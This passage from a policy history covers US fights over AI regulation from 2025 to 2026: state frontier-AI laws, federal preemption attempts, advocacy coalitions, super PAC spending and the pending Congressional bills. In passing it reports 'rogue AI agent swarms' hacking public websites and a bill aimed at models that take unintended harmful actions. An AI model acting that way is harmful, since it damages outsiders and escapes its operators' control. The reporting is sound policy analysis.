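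Republican staff and lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis deserved all the credit, and Van Beek endorsed the two men's own account. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. She had worked on children's online safety for years and may not have needed much persuading. The safety groups had helped keep the clause controversial for six weeks, but there is no comparable evidence that they swayed any of the deciding votes. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network sounded much like a spectator when he told Woolf that everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there".

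### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

States were now free to continue, and California moved first. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, had introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, in January 2025. At first it dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added disclosure rules, following the advice of experts whom Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

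The law places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employee whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

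Encode and a progressive group, Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. Trade associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European arrangements. Before the bill passed, Wiener gave up one substantial provision, a requirement for outside audits.

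New York's RAISE Act lost more before it was signed. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025, with large majorities from both parties, prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition, borrowed much of California's wording, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law kept a tougher 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. Safety groups had lobbied for the bill, and technology investors had lobbied against it. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported that in November an industry super PAC had made the bill's sponsor, Assemblyman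 Alex Bores, its first electoral target.

The two laws are the first American statutes that bind frontier developers on catastrophic risk, but neither lets a state stop a dangerous model from being built, and both fall far short of the licensing that advocates wanted in 2023. The industry's overreach in Congress may have helped them pass. A consultant to the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that the clause had made it harder for national Democrats to lobby against state bills, as Nancy Pelosi had against SB 1047.

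The laws also turned out to be similar, which weakened the argument about fifty rulebooks. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment pointed to a Michigan Republican's bill with transparency rules like those in other states, and thought that convergence among states could prepare the way for a national standard. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, likewise found a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. By June 2026 lawyers at DLA Piper counted three state laws on frontier developers.

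### Preemption returns

Trump himself joined the push for preemption in November 2025, demanding "one Federal Standard" and telling Republicans to put it in the annual defence bill or pass it separately, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Republicans could not agree, and preemption failed in Congress for the second time in five months. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser, David Sacks, represented Big Tech.

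Trump then acted alone, signing an order on 11 December that told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The order also withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override conflicting state laws. Lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center object that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state's law in this way (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

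Courts had not settled the question by late November 2026. In May of that year, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notices to consumers, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the 2024 act. The pressure may have contributed to the change, but the legislature also had other critics to satisfy, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

### From Bannon to Nader

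The alliance that had formed against the moratorium now tried to state what it supported. On 4 March 2026 FLI published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which participants had drafted in workshops and ratified in New Orleans. Its endorsers included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals signed too. So did Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI and a member of ARI's staff.

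The declaration has 33 principles. Several are about catastrophic risk, and one of them would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Others would require off-switches and labels on AI-generated content, deny AI systems legal personhood, and expose executives to criminal penalties for certain harms. FLI's poll of 1,004 likely voters found 69 percent in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. The campaign's sponsor chose the questions, so the poll is weak evidence of how people would vote.

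The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* said that the new allies did not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. They did not have to share them to sign the declaration. A union could sign out of concern for jobs and a pastor out of concern for the family, and both would still be endorsing a ban on superintelligence. The declaration also did not address whether a federal law should override the states, the question that was dividing Congress.

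### Humans First

Humans First, one of the signatories, was soon accused of being a front. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traced it to a project of the Center for AI Safety, which had received early money from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. In March 2026 the group brought Allen together with Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser known for his work in the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement, at a meeting in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021.

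Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, wrote that effective altruists had merely changed "the wrapper on a product". The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, claimed that the movement hired Republican lobbyists for "cover" while its staff, donors and aims remained overwhelmingly Democratic. Kremer answered that Humans First had separated from the center before she arrived and had taken no money from Moskovitz, and that she did not know who he was. She said she had joined because of stories about chatbots manipulating children. She said of the relaunch that left and right "operate in completely different ways" and that a joint organisation would not have worked.

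The critics are right about where Humans First came from, but their account explains much less about why conservatives distrust the industry. Bannon, Greene and 17 Republican governors had fought the moratorium well before Kremer took over, so their objections did not originate with the group.

Its first large effort was a letter to Trump in May, which more than 60 of his allies signed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they wanted mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous frontier systems before release. Bannon was now asking for something close to the licensing that had made the advocates look extreme in 2023. Trump did not immediately agree, and in the same week he backed out of signing a planned executive order on AI, after what Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) described as pressure from the industry's leaders.

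### Can the alliance agree on a law?

Leicht had warned early in 2025 that state bills and alliances of convenience would damage safety advocates' credibility. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered a better test of his warning. The bill would have written much of the state frontier laws into federal law and strengthened CAISI, the government's testing centre. In return, it would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the bill could override all three state frontier laws.

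Roll Call (2026) reported that Steinhauser praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption. Carson said it would turn the existing floor of state protections into a federal ceiling. ARI ran advertisements against Trahan in Massachusetts, including one that showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. In *The Flood*, Leicht complained that the campaign linked preemption to murders and school shootings and ignored what the draft would do for safety.

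Leicht attributed this to the "almost impossibly broad" alliance that AI safety groups had joined to beat the moratorium. He thought the alliance was very good at blocking proposals, but most of its child-safety groups, unions and populists would never trade away state laws for narrow rules on frontier models, which were not why they had joined. AI safety groups therefore could not accept such a trade either, even when it might be good for safety. Leicht worried that politicians who cared about the problem would see what had happened to Trahan and keep quiet. He did not consider the strategy unreasonable, but he wanted donors to support other groups that could try different ones.

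ARI's record gives this some support. In June 2025 Carson had said there was "room for a debate" about preempting a targeted set of state laws as part of a federal framework. A year later Obernolte and Trahan offered something like that, and ARI campaigned against it. ARI's arguments had also broadened. In its *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*, Carson spoke of children, workers and limits on data centres, and ARI's partner Demand Progress added electricity bills and military targeting. The document did not mention ARI's worry about losing control of AI.

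But there was also a case against the draft on safety grounds alone. Charlie Bullock (2026), a lawyer writing for the Institute for Law & AI in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it preempted so much state law. The website TensorFeed pointed out that the draft would replace California's million-dollar penalties with risk plans checked against voluntary standards.

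Obernolte and Trahan came back in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the conflict remained. Fathom, a nonprofit that had endorsed the March declaration, broke with others in the alliance and welcomed the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

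In September much of the alliance did agree on terms for a federal law. Safety organisations, consumer groups and the Institute for Family Studies sent Senate leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asking for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent evaluations. They also wanted any federal law to leave states free to go further. Leicht had underestimated how much these groups could agree on, although a page of minimum conditions is far easier to sign than a bill of several hundred pages.

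Congress then moved toward the advocates' position. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, published on 19 November, would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. By 4 December, Congress had three serious frontier bills before it, and none preempted stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this a remarkable shift. ARI and its partners had gambled that the terms would improve if they waited, and on paper the terms did improve. These events also support state legislation, contrary to Leicht's earlier advice. Without SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Congress would have had little to copy in a federal bill, and the advocates would have had nothing to protect from preemption.

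None of this is law. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take over the House in January 2027, which makes another moratorium there unlikely. But a bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has tried to abolish state AI laws by executive order.

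## The claim that the doomers were wrong, and what followed, August 2025 to December 2026

Until the summer of 2025, critics of AI safety advocates in Washington mostly made political arguments, saying the advocates had lost their allies and backed rules that might slow America down. In August, David Sacks argued that the advocates had also been wrong about the technology. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which Sam Altman had compared to a PhD-level expert. The model scored well on benchmarks, but the launch had bugs and many users were disappointed.

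### Sacks's argument from GPT-5

*David Sacks is correct*, a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the argument in full. Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives" depended on a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. If that were happening, he argued, one company should have been pulling away. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies overtook one another with each release, and models were specialising in areas such as coding or mathematics.

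Sacks was also reassured that five American companies were competing at the frontier, so no single one could hold all the power. He thought the most likely bad outcome was that government and a dominant company would work together to use AI for censorship, and that competition made this harder. People also still had to set models' goals, prompt them and check their work, so he considered predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". He acknowledged that the situation could change. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, was less careful, calling the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong". Cowen, who liked GPT-5, agreed with Sacks that it counted against the more extreme scenarios.

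The argument is effective against the forecast Sacks described, and the evidence in 2025 did go against one company pulling far ahead. But people can fear losing control of AI without expecting one company to win. Several companies with similar models could each lose control of a model, and close competition leaves each company less time for testing.

His claim about jobs was already disputed. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, cited a survey that recorded a 140 percent jump in layoffs that July and linked nearly half of them to AI and "technological updates". That category is broad, and one month's figures are limited evidence.

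The safety side first replied that Sacks had misread GPT-5. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued that the model was not much bigger than its predecessors, so nobody should have expected a leap, and that OpenAI had been wrong to give the name to a refinement. It also cited METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long they take a human. GPT-5 fell on the same exponential curve as earlier models. Transformer worried that the launch would give people like Sacks "a false sense of security". The same issue reported a METR finding that weakens this reply a little. AI agents often wrote code that worked but needed repairs before anyone could use it, so automatic scoring may overstate how useful the agents are.

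MIT Technology Review put the question to 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and published the interviews in December 2025 (Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* gives the introduction). Most of them said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. This had not changed their minds about the danger. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case had never been "about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said experts had once put AGI many decades away and now mostly put it between a few years and 20 years away. She thought even 30 years would justify a large effort. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest".

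Russell's reply is logically sound but politically awkward. Advocates had asked Congress for urgent action, and the urgency rested largely on short timelines. A lawmaker who heard that the predicted date had slipped could reasonably have turned to other issues.

The lull had ended by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear gain in finding them. By September two senators were writing to their leaders about "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that models do little without heavy prompting. His observation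 about competition held up better, since several companies were still contending for the lead in December 2026. Events contradicted Krishnan's verdict within a year, and one disappointing release had never been enough evidence for it.

### The charge that donors bought public fear

Americans had meanwhile grown more suspicious of AI, and in November 2025 Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reported the claim and the replies in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on tech culture who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traced much of their money to a few donors in or near effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. By her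 count they had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. She called the movement "top down" rather than grassroots.

In one poll, 83 percent of Chinese respondents and 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Sacks attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

Weiss-Blatt's map is useful, and Bordelon's reporting in 2023 had already shown how much of the field depended on Moskovitz's foundation. The claim that this money shaped public opinion has much weaker support. China and the United States differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a few donors. The $1 billion also covers years of grants, including technical research. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs,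 not the fears these donors paid to spread. The midterms later supported this view. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and opposition to data centres was never the message of groups worried about extinction.

Sacks also questioned the motives of safety advocates, chiefly Anthropic, which he said was stirring up fear to obtain rules its rivals could not bear. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes him calling this a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". (Platformer's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Anthropic did support regulation that its competitors opposed, and a company can gain from rules that it can afford to follow more easily than others can. But SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic. It spares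 the start-ups that such a strategy would be meant to crush, and Anthropic's larger rivals could certainly afford to publish the safety framework it requires.

Safety advocates were not simply Anthropic's allies, either. In November 2026, *AISN #85*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), described a dispute among them over whether to press developers to stop advancing AI or to help the ones they considered most responsible stay ahead. Anthropic's business makes sense only on the second view.

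### Lobbying money on both sides

The $1 billion cannot be compared directly with industry spending, because companies do not report what they spend on shaping opinion. Lobbying is easier to compare. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that clients paid Washington lobbying firms almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That total can include work on other subjects, because a filing that mentions AI may cover them too, and it excludes companies' in-house lobbyists. Some of the money came from the industry's opponents, including more than $1 million from the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect copyright.

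Public Citizen found that corporations and their trade groups hired 5,016 AI lobbyists in 2025, or 82 percent of the total, counting each lobbyist once per client. Unions, universities and advocacy groups of every kind hired the other 1,094, and safety organisations accounted for a small part of that number. The former staff of the Center for AI Policy had made a rough estimate that all direct advocacy for AI safety cost about $20 million a year. The true figure would have to be several times higher for the two sides to be spending equally.

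### Super PACs and the midterms

Leading the Future, the super PAC network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* traced several of the people behind it to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, and its methods to the cryptocurrency industry's political campaign. That industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had shown in 2024 that a large enough fund could punish a few critics and make the rest cautious. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two directors, was also a spokesman for Fairshake. He and his colleague Zac Moffatt said they were building a "counterforce" to a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down.

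Brad Carson of ARI and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, set up a rival network, Public First, which supports tighter regulation. Like Leading the Future, it has one arm for each party. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, including $20 million reported in July 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) noted that the company had barred the use of its money on elections, but a nonprofit that receives a large grant for its other work can spend more of its remaining money on campaigns.

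The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (Sledge, using federal election records, put the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.) Bores came second, even though the safety side had outspent the industry by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry had defeated one of its best-known opponents but got another supporter of regulation in his place.

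Over the whole election cycle, the two networks of AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported a separate count, which put spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million by mid-October. The two totals overlap and measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Still, the safety side was plainly no longer far outspent in elections, as it was in lobbying. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

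Leading the Future grew cautious after the primaries. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. It spent heavily in only one competitive race, putting $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

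Both sides' win rates should be read with caution. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed that Fairshake's 92 percent success rate came mostly from easy races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The same caution applies to Tomorrow Together, a committee for candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres, which won all six of its races. Most Republicans backed by either AI network in close races lost, including those backed by the safety side. Party explains these losses better than AI does, since Democrats took both chambers that year.

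Advocates quickly claimed the result as a victory. In *Statement* (Kleinman, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy announced that the "pro-human movement" was winning. Chow (2026) concluded in Time's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres had helped Democrats. But Hashim (2026) wrote in Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local contests. Hiscott and Hendrycks thought AI's effect on congressional races was unclear. In a poll they cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more named corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran.

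Leading the Future had promised to make candidates afraid to support regulation, and its failure to do so is easier to see. Few members of the new Congress will have concluded from the 2026 elections that they would lose their seats for opposing the AI industry.

### The White House after Mythos

The administration began to change course in spring 2026, well before any votes. After Vance's "hand-wringing" speech in Paris in 2025, officials had treated government review of new models as a discarded Biden idea, but Anthropic's Mythos model led them to reconsider. According to Platformer, officials believed that the model posed national security risks, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. In early May the New York Times reported that officials were discussing an executive order to set up a working group on oversight, and possibly a formal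 government review of new models. The same week, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the government early access to their new models.

CAISI, the renamed safety institute, was to do the testing. Its survival in 2025, which had looked like a small consolation for advocates, meant that the government had an agency to test Mythos and its successors.

Policy toward Anthropic was close to incoherent. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Some officials were now phasing out Anthropic's products while others worked to give more agencies access to Mythos. Critics of the planned reviews feared that the administration would hold back models it considered "woke" or demand favours in exchange for approval. Safety advocates had seldom had to address that problem when they proposed licensing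 in 2023, because they pictured a regulator they trusted.

In May, Trump backed out of signing the planned order after pressure from technology leaders, Fortune reported. Reviews still continued in some form. In December, Hashim and colleagues described a bill requiring federal approval before a model's release as a formal version of what the administration was already doing.

This episode counts against the verdict of 2025 more than anything advocates did that spring. White House officials who had dismissed the danger changed their minds because a model frightened them, although advocates had predicted such a model and some had worked for years to keep a testing office open.

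### September 2026 in Congress

In September, warnings from AI researchers alarmed Congress too. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think the technology might wipe out humanity this decade. Several current employees publicly agreed, including Samuel Marks, who wrote that extinction could come within a few years.

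Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, an idea Ted Lieu had been suggesting privately to Democratic leaders.

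Some of the proposals predated the alarm. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, already had a bill to require a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut an AI system down. Solender (2026) reported a few days later, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had pressed for a vote on a federal programme to evaluate AI systems, which they had first proposed a year earlier. Lieu's position had changed since 2024, when he was still asking what specific threat a law would stop. Advocates had since supplied lawmakers with specific threats and draft bills, and Coxon's post gave members a reason to take them up.

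A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. Moran had co-written the kill-switch bill but asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should not "smother American innovation" and planned no broad AI bill before a six-week recess.

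Critics on the left rejected the alarm for another reason. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed. Coxon fits that theory poorly, since he gave up his equity to warn of extinction.

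On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reported that he saw a "SICK conspiracy" behind efforts to limit AI and considered himself a sufficient guardrail. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found that no vote was scheduled on any of the main Senate proposals. The skeptics' charge of panic fits the first few days, when members called for action before deciding what to do, but it fits less well with what came after the election.

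### The bills pending in December

By 4 December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who evaluates models | Main rule | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | Government may block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
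| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Approval required before release | No Republican sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, even for internal use | Most measures start only after 18 months |

The MONITOR Act is the kind of licensing law advocates wanted in 2023. The SAFE AI Act goes further in some respects. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, and it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues thought this power was enough to ban fully automated AI research, which is how many advocates expect people to lose control. They also considered an 18-month delay very long at the current pace of progress.

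None of these bills is law, and the outgoing Congress has little time left. Hashim predicted after the election that a strong bill would pass early in 2027. He thought that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and that Trump might sign a bill he would have refused a year before.

Trump has sent conflicting signals. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, which has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In early November Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". If he vetoes a bill, 56 Democratic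 senators would need 11 Republican votes to override him.
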